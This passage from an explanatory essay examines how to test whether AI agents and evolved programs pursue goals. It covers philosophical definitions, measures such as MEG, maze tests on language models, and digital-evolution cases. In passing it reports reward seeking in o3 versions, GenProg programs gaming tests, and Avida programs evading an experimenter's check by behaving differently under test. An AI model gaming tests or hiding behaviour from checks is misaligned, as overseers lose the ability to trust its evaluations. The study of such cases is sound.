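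Researchers have since asked a related question, whether more reinforcement learning makes a language model pursue whatever produces its reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, sided with their grader more often when they predicted that it would reward something different from what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

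The two results need not conflict, because the models and their training differed. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect if the learner is too limited, trains too briefly or happens not to find the behaviour. The failure to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3 is therefore evidence about that model and its training run, but only weak evidence about what longer or more varied training would favour.

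## Testing whether the behaviour is directed at a goal

A market or search that would favour pursuing a goal may still have kept agents with fixed habits. The fifth judgement therefore depends on testing the agent itself. People disagree about what those tests should look for, just as biologists and philosophers disagreed about animals, and that disagreement carries over to current methods for AI.

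### Programs, persistence and a marble in a bowl

Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when a program guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected in 1977 that nobody can see the program. We judge that a salmon is heading for its home stream by watching the salmon, so Nagel wanted to define goal-directedness by behaviour. He also thought Mayr's definition was too broad, because it included things like the knee reflex, which is automatic and doesn't seem to pursue a goal.

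Nagel's own definition requires plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances. His example was how the human body keeps the water content of the blood near 90%.

However, a marble in a bowl seems to pass this test. It ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, and it rolls back if we nudge it. Nagel added a requirement to exclude outcomes that follow from simple physical law, but Okasha finds this requirement obscure and thinks that attempts to define goal-directedness this way have probably failed. Such definitions also do not easily account for goals that a system cannot reach, as when a salmon swims towards a stream that has dried up.

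Okasha rejects Nagel's objection to Mayr, because how we detect a goal is different from what a goal is. But he doesn't accept Mayr's appeal to a program either, since genes respond too much to their surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. He suggests looking instead for an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to cause the process. If goal-directed processes share nothing like this, the label may only group things that seem purposeful to people.

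A ridge halfway down the bowl would stop the marble for good, because the marble would have to roll uphill to get past it. A test of an AI agent should therefore include obstacles that the agent can get round only by moving away from the outcome for a while. *Portia* spiders make such detours by a rule of thumb, so passing the test would show that an agent's behaviour is goal-directed, but not that the agent represents a goal.

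### When talk of goals is literally true

Okasha thinks that behaviour is literally goal-directed when it comes from a represented goal, as much human action does and some animal behaviour probably does. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for this. In one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. In the other, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action and checks whether the rat can learn the change.

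Both tests can be applied to AI. An investigator can tell an agent that saving tokens no longer has any value, or that long answers now earn the reward that short ones used to earn. Okasha considers the second of Dickinson's tests too strict, because an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causes and effects. An agent that fails this test may therefore still have a goal.

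Describing something as having a goal can also be useful without being literally true. Biologists often describe an organism as trying to leave as many offspring as possible, which works because most of its traits evolved to serve that end. The description misleads when traits serve different ends. For example, an ant infected with a certain parasite climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the parasite complete its life cycle but doesn't help the ant leave offspring. The lines of a prompt could also serve different ends if one spread because it saved money and another because it impressed the engineers who chose what to copy.

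If a simple mechanism explains the behaviour, as in *Portia*, describing it in terms of goals adds nothing and can mislead. Okasha doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria for distinguishing such behaviour from goal-directed behaviour.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, roughly as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) puts it, there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well treating it as one predicts its behaviour. A goal established by such predictive success is an as-if goal.

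Dennett thinks the stance is more useful for some things than for others. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which we couldn't explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. The thermostat is a borderline case because the two kinds of description are about equally simple. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends studying thermostats as if they were agents, even if they lack something that true agents have.

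In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used a calculation to choose between treating a system as a device and treating it as an agent. They moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In one set of models, the triangle was a device whose next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. In the other, it was an agent that usually took a shortest route to one of the balloons. They gave each set a starting probability of one half, then used Bayes' rule to update it according to how well the set predicted the moves.

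The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path in nats. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent models by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The path that changes direction appears to come from a device until the agent models allow for a change of goal, which lowers the agent models' figure from 92.1 to 30.3. So when the test finds no goal, it may only be because nobody tried the right one. The random path is attributed to a device with a probability of 92%, although no simple device explains it well. The method compares only two explanations, so it has to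 favour one even when both are poor.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe completely, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

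In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change in the ice should then choose left, while a mouse with a habit of heading right will keep doing so.

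This test is stricter than opening a window to see whether the heating runs longer. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns usually fails the test, while the reinforcement learning that produced it passes.

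The market experiment as a whole also meets this standard, because the same starting prompt evolved differently under the two payment rules, even though no single agent had to detect the difference. To test an individual agent, an investigator should therefore stop all copying and rewriting during the test and tell the agent what has changed. Fixed weights don't prevent a language model from passing, because it can often respond to such information within a conversation.

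### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise Kenton and colleagues' test for giving only a yes or no, and for depending on which parts of the system a modeller labels as mechanisms. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random:

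MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here *U* is the supposed goal, written as a utility function, and π is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of possible actions. The model policy π^maxent is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at the goal. The maximum is over all levels of success, so a system that is bad at achieving the goal can still count as goal-directed. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

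Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because MEG measures how predictable the mouse's success or failure is, not which of the two occurs.

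The result depends on which outcomes the investigator measures. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that acts predictably counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against computing a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes. The measure also covers only the situations the system meets. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always turned right out of habit would get the maximum score of 0.69.

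### Tests on language models

A poor result may also mean that a system lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by using subtasks to infer what each model can do, then measuring how fully the model uses those abilities towards a given goal. For example, if a model completes each of three independent steps 90% of the time, it should complete the whole task about 73% of the time. If it completes only 40%, something other than a lack of ability explains the shortfall. On this measure, most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

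*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B steers through mazes to a goal square. Reflecting the mazes, rotating them, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference to how well the agent did, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the upper right.

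Another change did reveal something like a habit of fetching keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key 67% of the time. The model may have moved towards keys because they usually matter in games and stories.

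Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze with the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted the map. This is some evidence that the model represents a goal, but the information a probe reads may play no part in choosing the action. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to alter the internal state and see whether the action changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems with a mechanism that stores a goal from systems that only appear to have one.

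Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have recognisable traces inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But networks with very different weights can behave the same way, so it seems better to look for traces of goals in a network's activity while it works on a task.

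In all these experiments the researchers supplied the task. They show how to test for a goal, not that selection can produce one.

### Twenty altered situations

Suppose we suspect that an agent from a competitive market has the goal of keeping its costs low. It can handle a job by answering briefly, showing full working, calling a calculator or passing the job to another agent. We write 20 situations that are new to the agent and set the prices so that each action is the cheapest in five of them. The other three actions are always priced equally. The agent sees the prices and takes the cheapest action 18 times.

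A simple goal model gives the cheapest action a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. The log-likelihood of the agent's choices is then

18 ln 0.9 + 2 ln(0.1/3) ≈ −8.7

A uniform guess gives each action a probability of one quarter, for a total log probability of 20 ln 0.25 ≈ −27.7. The goal model's total is about 19 nats higher, so it makes these choices about 180 million times as probable. Dividing by 20 gives an estimated MEG of 0.95 nats per situation, out of a possible 1.39.

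The goal model's 19-nat advantage over a uniform guess is strong evidence that the agent was not choosing at random, but nobody suspected that it was. If a brief answer had been the cheapest action in all 20 situations, the rule "always answer briefly" would have made exactly the same predictions as the goal model. The advantage would still have been 19 nats, and we could not have used it to tell whether the agent had a goal or a habit.

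Suppose each job also comes with a note recommending one of the actions, and the note recommends the cheapest one in only ten situations. The agent made two mistakes, both brief answers, and the note had recommended one of them. We can compare the goal with two habits, giving each model the probability that best fits the agent's choices.

| Model | Choices it gets right | Log-likelihood | Advantage over a uniform guess |
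|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer briefly | 7 | −27.2 | 0.5 |
| Follow the note | 10 | −24.8 | 2.9 |
| Take the cheapest action | 18 | −8.7 | 19.0 |

A more elaborate habit might do better. At the extreme, a list with a separate rule for each situation would get all 20 choices right and beat the goal model by 8.7 nats. But someone would have to pick each rule from four possibilities after seeing what the agent did. If we add a penalty of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for each rule, the list's total is 27.7 nats, which is no better than a uniform guess. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method similarly gives longer descriptions a lower starting probability.

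The goal model needs a penalty too. If we picked "low cost" as the goal from a list of 50 candidates, the penalty is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. A habit made of six rules that also got 18 choices right would have a penalty of 8.3 nats, so the goal would lead by only 4.4 nats, or about 80 to 1. It is safer to write down both the goal and the best rival habit before the test, and then choose situations in which they predict different actions.

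### What training can and cannot tell us

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state because the state goes with pellets. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions without pursuing anything. It learned to produce the label "panda" from internal patterns that go with pictures of pandas.

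AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system gets the correct output for each input, and its outputs don't affect which inputs come next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a reward, and each action affects the next situation. To do well overall, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available.

Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

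*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 unit and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a room where the next action earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for entering the room rises towards 9, and the system learns to give up the immediate unit. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He thinks it is what gives a system goals, and that supervised learning lacks it.

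Butlin's standard for having a goal excludes systems that learn which of several levers gives the most reward when pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. Selection in the token market was similar, because an agent's answer had no effect on the next sum. By this standard, such selection could give a line in a prompt a function but would not give the agent a goal.

Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system that has stopped learning is still an agent. Butlin says it is, because its history explains its outputs. Kenton and colleagues usually say it isn't, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Whether it would adapt is the more useful question for someone who has to predict the system. Butlin also says his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit in the way psychologists do, and a habit built by Q-learning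 could fail both of Dickinson's tests.

Butlin also denies that a supervised copy of a reinforcement learner would be an agent, even if it behaved identically. But if the copy kept choosing well in situations that weren't in its training data, it would be just as hard to stop as the original. He argues similarly that base language models are not agents, because they learn to predict the next word of existing text, so their outputs never affect their inputs during training. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so this conclusion doesn't extend to every model in use.

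### Other goals, borrowed roles and older dispositions

Even when a goal model predicts behaviour better than every habit model, a different goal may fit equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score describes only how well a system fits the modeller's framework. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether behaviour can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents.

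These arguments make it unreasonable to claim that an agent has exactly one goal, but we can still distinguish two goals that call for different actions in some situation. MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a grid to a goal region. When they widened the region from one square to three, the agent's MEG for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares. Blocking those squares would show whether it would use the others.

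More data of the same kind won't always show which goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect one thing only through another, the system must appear at least as directed at the intermediate thing as at the final one. For example, an agent that wants to save money, and can do so only by saving tokens, will appear at least as directed at saving tokens as at saving money. To tell the two goals apart, the investigator has to change the situation so that saving tokens no longer saves money, for instance by making long answers cheaper than short ones. An agent that wants to save money should then start writing longer answers.

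A language model may also be imitating a character who has goals. "You are a silent calculator" describes a character, and a model trained on many stories can predict how such a character would deal with an obstacle. The 20 situations don't rule this out. We can keep the prices the same and change the role, for example to a talkative tutor. If the agent stops choosing the cheapest action, the behaviour depended on the role. We can also keep the role and test situations in which talking saves money. An agent that is only playing the part will stay silent even then.

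The behaviour could also predate the selection, because the model's training may have taught it to choose cheap options whenever it sees a price list, whatever the prompt says. To check this, the investigator should test the founding prompt on the same model in the same 20 situations. If the model picks the cheapest action 17 times, the evolved prompt's 18 is no evidence that selection added anything. If it does so only eight times, luck is an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about twice in 1,000 tests. The change could still have come from the rewriting step, so the investigator should also test prompts from a neutral run.

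## Checking the method on digital evolution, where the history is recorded

Digital evolution is selection among programs or simulated creatures inside a computer. Researchers can save the ancestors, repeat a run and test any two competitors against each other, which nobody can do with a commercial market. The best-known results date from the 1990s and 2000s, before anyone selected among language-model agents, and the systems are very simple. They are still a good check on the five judgements, because we can often find out whether a judgement about them was right.

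### What a full ancestry adds

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated swimmers, some of which had a small fin on their backs in what looked like a carefully chosen place. The fin had no use. Its ancestry shows that it began as a large block, which a random mutation added early on and which later got in the way of swimming. Mutations in Krcah's program could shrink or move a body part but never delete one, so selection favoured smaller blocks in less obstructive places. An observer who saw only the final swimmer might guess that the fin kept it steady.

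Ancestry can also show that selection opposed a step toward a successful trait. Richard Lenski's team worked with Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves and get extra processing time for performing logical operations. The hardest operation was checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half the populations evolved it, each in a different way. In several of them, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half, before a later mutation completed the operation. Selection explains why the operation spread once it was complete. But someone who assumed that every ancestor of a successful prompt improved on the one before could get the prompt's history badly wrong.

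### Criteria that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks controlling the joints. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and he hoped for legs or snake-like movement. The early winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep going. Sims had to let the creatures settle before the program began scoring their motion.

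Sims wanted speed and selected for it, but he didn't want falling. Falling isn't a goal of the creatures either, since a tall body topples whether or not that raises its score. A creature with the goal of moving would look for another way to move after it fell. The settling period is a rough test of this, because a creature that moved only by falling would then score almost nothing.

GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced similar results. When its users tested a sorting program by checking that the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted those files, which left the test with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that program and all the others, including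 many that were plainly broken.

Selection can't have favoured programs that deleted the files over peers that received the same score. If every program gets full marks, the covariance between deleting files and success is zero. The deletion was a chance variation with a dramatic effect, but an investigator who found the missing files next to a perfect score could easily mistake it for a cheat that selection had favoured.

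In a third experiment, neural networks appeared to learn but were exploiting a pattern in the test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, so they randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation. But food and poison always appeared in alternation, and the best networks ate one object and refused the next by reversing their most recent reward. These networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed.

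These networks would have passed a careless test of goal-directed behaviour, because they did equally well whichever objects were poisonous, as a learning agent would. Only changing the order of the objects reveals that they were following a rule of alternating. In a random order, that rule would be right about half the time, no better than chance. A test of an AI agent has the same weakness if it varies, for example, the goal's location but always presents the tasks in the same order.

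### Programs that "played dead"

Charles Ofria used Avida to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. He didn't want them to evolve to copy themselves faster as well, so whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, so mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

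Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. Suppose such a mutant has a 50% chance of passing the test and then leaves 1.5 times as many copies per generation as its rivals. After two generations, its expected number of descendants is 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 times a rival's, so the mutant has an advantage on average as long as no further mutation triggers another test. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

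Selection favoured programs that copied quickly in the main population but looked slow in the test. This trait defeated the purpose of the test, which Ofria had set up to prevent fast copying. That makes it a better example of an undesigned function than Sims's falling creatures, which only showed that speed was a poor measure of walking.

This case still isn't evidence of a goal. The first kind of program had a fixed response to particular inputs, and the second kind didn't need to detect the test. When Ofria changed the test, the lineages adapted through new mutations, but no program looked for another way to hide. "Playing dead" is a good description of the effect but not of the mechanism. The case is a real counterpart to the invented prompt that made the AI careful only with the quality team.

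### Tierra and its parasites

Ofria's test was at least a stated criterion. The biologist Thomas Ray wanted programs that would evolve without one. In Tierra, which Ray (1991) introduced in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, no part of the system scores the programs. They share a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions and take turns using the processor. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself:

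1. It searches for the markers at its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It runs a copying procedure, which fills the block one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the copy, which gets its own turns on the processor, and starts again.

When the memory is 80% full, the system begins deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that make the most errors. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. A program can't overwrite another's memory, but it can read and run the instructions there.

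Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* explains how one flipped bit can produce a parasite. The pattern 1100 marks the copying procedure and 1110 marks the program's end. If a mutation in instruction 42 turns the first pattern into the second, the program's search for its end stops too early. It calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying procedure and can't reproduce alone. But their search for the procedure continues into neighbouring memory, and if a full-length program is close enough, they run its procedure to copy themselves. This harms the host only through competition, which is strong because the parasite has fewer instructions to copy.

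Tierra automatically saved new types of program that copied themselves successfully, together with the name of each type's immediate ancestor. Ray could then test them in pairs. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted with the original program but died out when paired with one 79-instruction type. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could coexist with that type. Fourteen other programs of the same length could not, so length alone doesn't explain its success.

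Even this record has gaps. The successful descendant contains seven instructions of unknown origin. Parasites can move code between programs, so a program's lines don't always all come from one ancestor. The same is true of a prompt assembled from several sources.

Ray's intentions are harder to reconstruct than the programs' ancestry. He could set the processor time so that selection favoured short programs, long ones or neither. Where he favoured short ones, he was selecting for copying that took little processor time, and parasitism was an unplanned way of achieving it. He told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, that he had "no idea" parasites and immune hosts would appear. He did point out in his own account that rules about memory determine whether relationships such as parasitism are possible, but he wrote that after seeing the results, so it doesn't show what he expected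 beforehand.

Later programs seem even more purposeful. Ray called some of them hyper-parasites because they captured the parasites' processor time. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the code jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. It also replaces the stored location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. But the code shows that the hyper-parasite runs the same steps whether or not a parasite is present, so it doesn't detect parasites or respond to them. Selection can explain why this arrangement spread.

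### Self-copying programs from random code

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code, whereas Ray began with a program that could already copy itself. Its main experiments used 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, in a tiny programming language where only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the system joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program for a limited time, splits it in two and returns the halves to the population, without ever scoring a string. The instructions and the data are the same bytes, so running a pair can rewrite either string.

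In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. A typical self-copier uses a loop that copies a byte to the other string, moves the reading and writing positions, and repeats. One wrote its copy backwards, which worked because its code was the same in both directions. To find where such programs came from, the researchers gave every byte a tag that was copied with it. In one run, they traced the first self-copier to a single string at about round 2,355.

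Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Self-copiers took over about as often without random mutation as with it. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers had planted a self-copier at the start.

Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the same researchers, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They point out that a takeover combines two events, the appearance of a self-copier and its spread. They built a detector that runs a string beside random bytes through five successive copyings, repeats this several times, and checks whether the string's code survives. They could then count how many programs it took, on average, to find the first self-copier.

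| Source of the programs | Programs tested per self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Interacting strings | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, about half instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Random search was therefore faster than interaction, but only with a suitable mix of bytes. Someone has to choose that mix, although making half the bytes instructions is a fairly obvious choice. Random search could not spread a self-copier through the population, because that requires programs to act on one another. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how copied pieces could combine, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

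How a trait first appears and how it spreads need different explanations, and only the explanation of its spread can involve selection for self-copying. The loop in the first self-copier had no selected function, but the loops in its descendants did. The line about silence also had no selected function when Claude first wrote it.

The absence of a trait doesn't show that selection rejected it, because the trait may never have arisen. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried two versions of SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Self-copiers that they wrote by hand often took over, but none arose from random code. The shortest ones they could write were 25 bytes long in one version and 60 in the other, probably too long to arise by chance. Similarly, a behaviour may be missing from a market of agents only because no rewriting step has ever produced it.

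No rule rewarded self-copying, but the researchers were looking for self-copiers and tried several languages to find them, so intention played some part in the result. The programs also did not pursue copying as a goal. A lone self-copier is the second string in its pair half the time, and the first string's code may then destroy it, which it has no way to avoid.

### Foraging without a reward

Evolved neural networks are closer to today's AI agents than 64-byte programs are. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a project at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents evolved long-distance foraging without rewards or any other learning signal. One of the project's simulated worlds is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents. The underlying study, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg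 and colleagues, 2025), reports that some populations grew to over 60,000.

Each agent has a small neural network with no memory. At every step, the network receives information about the agent's health and supplies, the resources on its own square and, in some runs, its compass direction. It then chooses an action such as moving, eating or reproducing. Agents need water and energy to survive, and biomass to reproduce. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with random changes.

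On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, the agents that began on land soon died of thirst. Those in the water multiplied. Some wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died. Their bodies left so much biomass on the beach that the sea could no longer support the population. In one run without compasses, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with compasses, agents began travelling between sea and land at around step 150,000 and had cleared the beach of biomass by step 200,000.

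The evidence for selection is good, although the study has no neutral run. Foraging evolved reliably only at intermediate mutation rates. With very small changes, new behaviour didn't appear, and with very large ones, children no longer resembled their parents enough to keep what had worked. Nobody rewarded foraging, but the researchers decided what agents needed to survive and reproduce, and they wanted to learn which conditions produce complex behaviour. They scattered biomass over the map at the start, including on the beach, and stranded agents added more when they died. In the run without compasses, these deaths had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land by step 50,000, so the researchers supplied only part of the food that made long trips worthwhile.

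Whether the foraging shows plasticity and persistence depends on what one changes. Bejjani and colleagues ran four populations of each kind on five maps of 512 by 512 squares. They counted a population as foraging if the biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak.

| Map | With compass: foraged | With compass: died out | Without compass: foraged | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
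| Beach | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Island | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Isthmus | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Channel | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Lake | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Agents with compasses did better on the island and the isthmus than on the channel and the lake. The researchers suggest this is because walking straight east or west always leads to water on the first two maps, while no such rule works everywhere on the other two. The agents' behavior looks more like following a fixed rule about direction than searching flexibly for water.

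Such a rule could still pass an easy version of both tests. An agent that heads for the sea whenever it is short of water would reach it from anywhere on the beach, even if someone pushed it sideways. Its behaviour would be goal-directed in the limited sense that a thermostat's is. But the table compares populations that evolved separately on each map, so it doesn't show what an agent from one map would do on another.

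A harder test would move the sea to the opposite side of the beach and leave the compass as it was. An agent with a fixed heading would walk inland and die. The test would be unfair to an agent that senses only its own square, because it couldn't know where the water had gone. It would better suit the agents that Bejjani and colleagues gave a view of the surrounding 7 by 7 squares. In an all-water world, these agents attacked less often than blind ones, but their attacks killed more often, which suggests that they used what they saw. An agent would pass the test if it turned towards the moved sea when some of it was in view.

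The study does show populations recovering from disturbances. On one large beach, biomass built up again at both ends after the first agents cleared it, and local groups evolved the long trips a second time. On the island, foraging became harder and agents died before they could return to water, until later generations reached the new deposits. These recoveries came from changes in the descendants of agents that had failed, so they are evidence about the population rather than about any agent's goal.

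### How much weight the anecdotes can bear

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Researchers whose experiments went as expected had nothing to submit, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often selection has unintended results. Its editors suggest surveying the field to find out how common such surprises are. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a result is possible.

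Many of the stories show only that a criterion was badly stated. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses Sims's falling creatures as a representative case of reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designer wanted. Sims's criterion completely explains why the creatures fell, and the test that accepted an empty list completely explains that program's output, so neither case gives any reason to look for a new purpose.

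The Avida and Tierra cases establish that selection can give a trait a function that nobody wanted, even one that defeats the experimenter's aim, and that this can happen without anyone scoring the results. None of the cases in this section shows an individual system finding a new way to an outcome after someone blocked the old one. But a program of 80 instructions or a network with about 22,000 adjustable numbers has little room to represent a goal. An agent built on a language model can reason about obstacles before any selection among prompts begins, so the fixed responses in these older systems are weak evidence about what selection would produce in such an agent.

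## Judging markets that select among AI systems

A commercial market leaves much less complete records than digital evolution does. Outsiders can usually see which products survived but not what their makers tried and dropped. Economists have argued since 1950 about how much one can infer from survival alone.

### Firms that look as if they maximise profit

Economic models usually assume that firms choose whatever earns the most profit. Alchian (1950) objected that nobody can follow that rule under uncertainty. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a narrower spread of outcomes, no one can tell beforehand which will earn more. He proposed instead that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasoning.

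Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) introduces the idea with drivers leaving Chicago by many routes. If only one route has petrol stations, only the cars on that route will still be moving the next day. An observer might credit their drivers with good planning, even if they had all chosen their route by tossing a coin.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximise profit. This is a stronger claim than Alchian's, which was only that survivors do better than their actual rivals. Alchian compares this to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf", in a passage quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007). Selection cannot favour profit-maximising firms if there are none.

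Later work supports Friedman only under certain conditions. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson showed that profit-maximising firms come to dominate if prices are fixed, every firm has the same technology and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. But Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that maximising expected profit for the owners is not the best way to survive. A firm that does this pays out so much in dividends that a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Prices also change as firms grow, which changes the ranking of firms by profit. Blume and Easley report that efficient firms can then lose out to inefficient ones.

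### When markets favour correct beliefs

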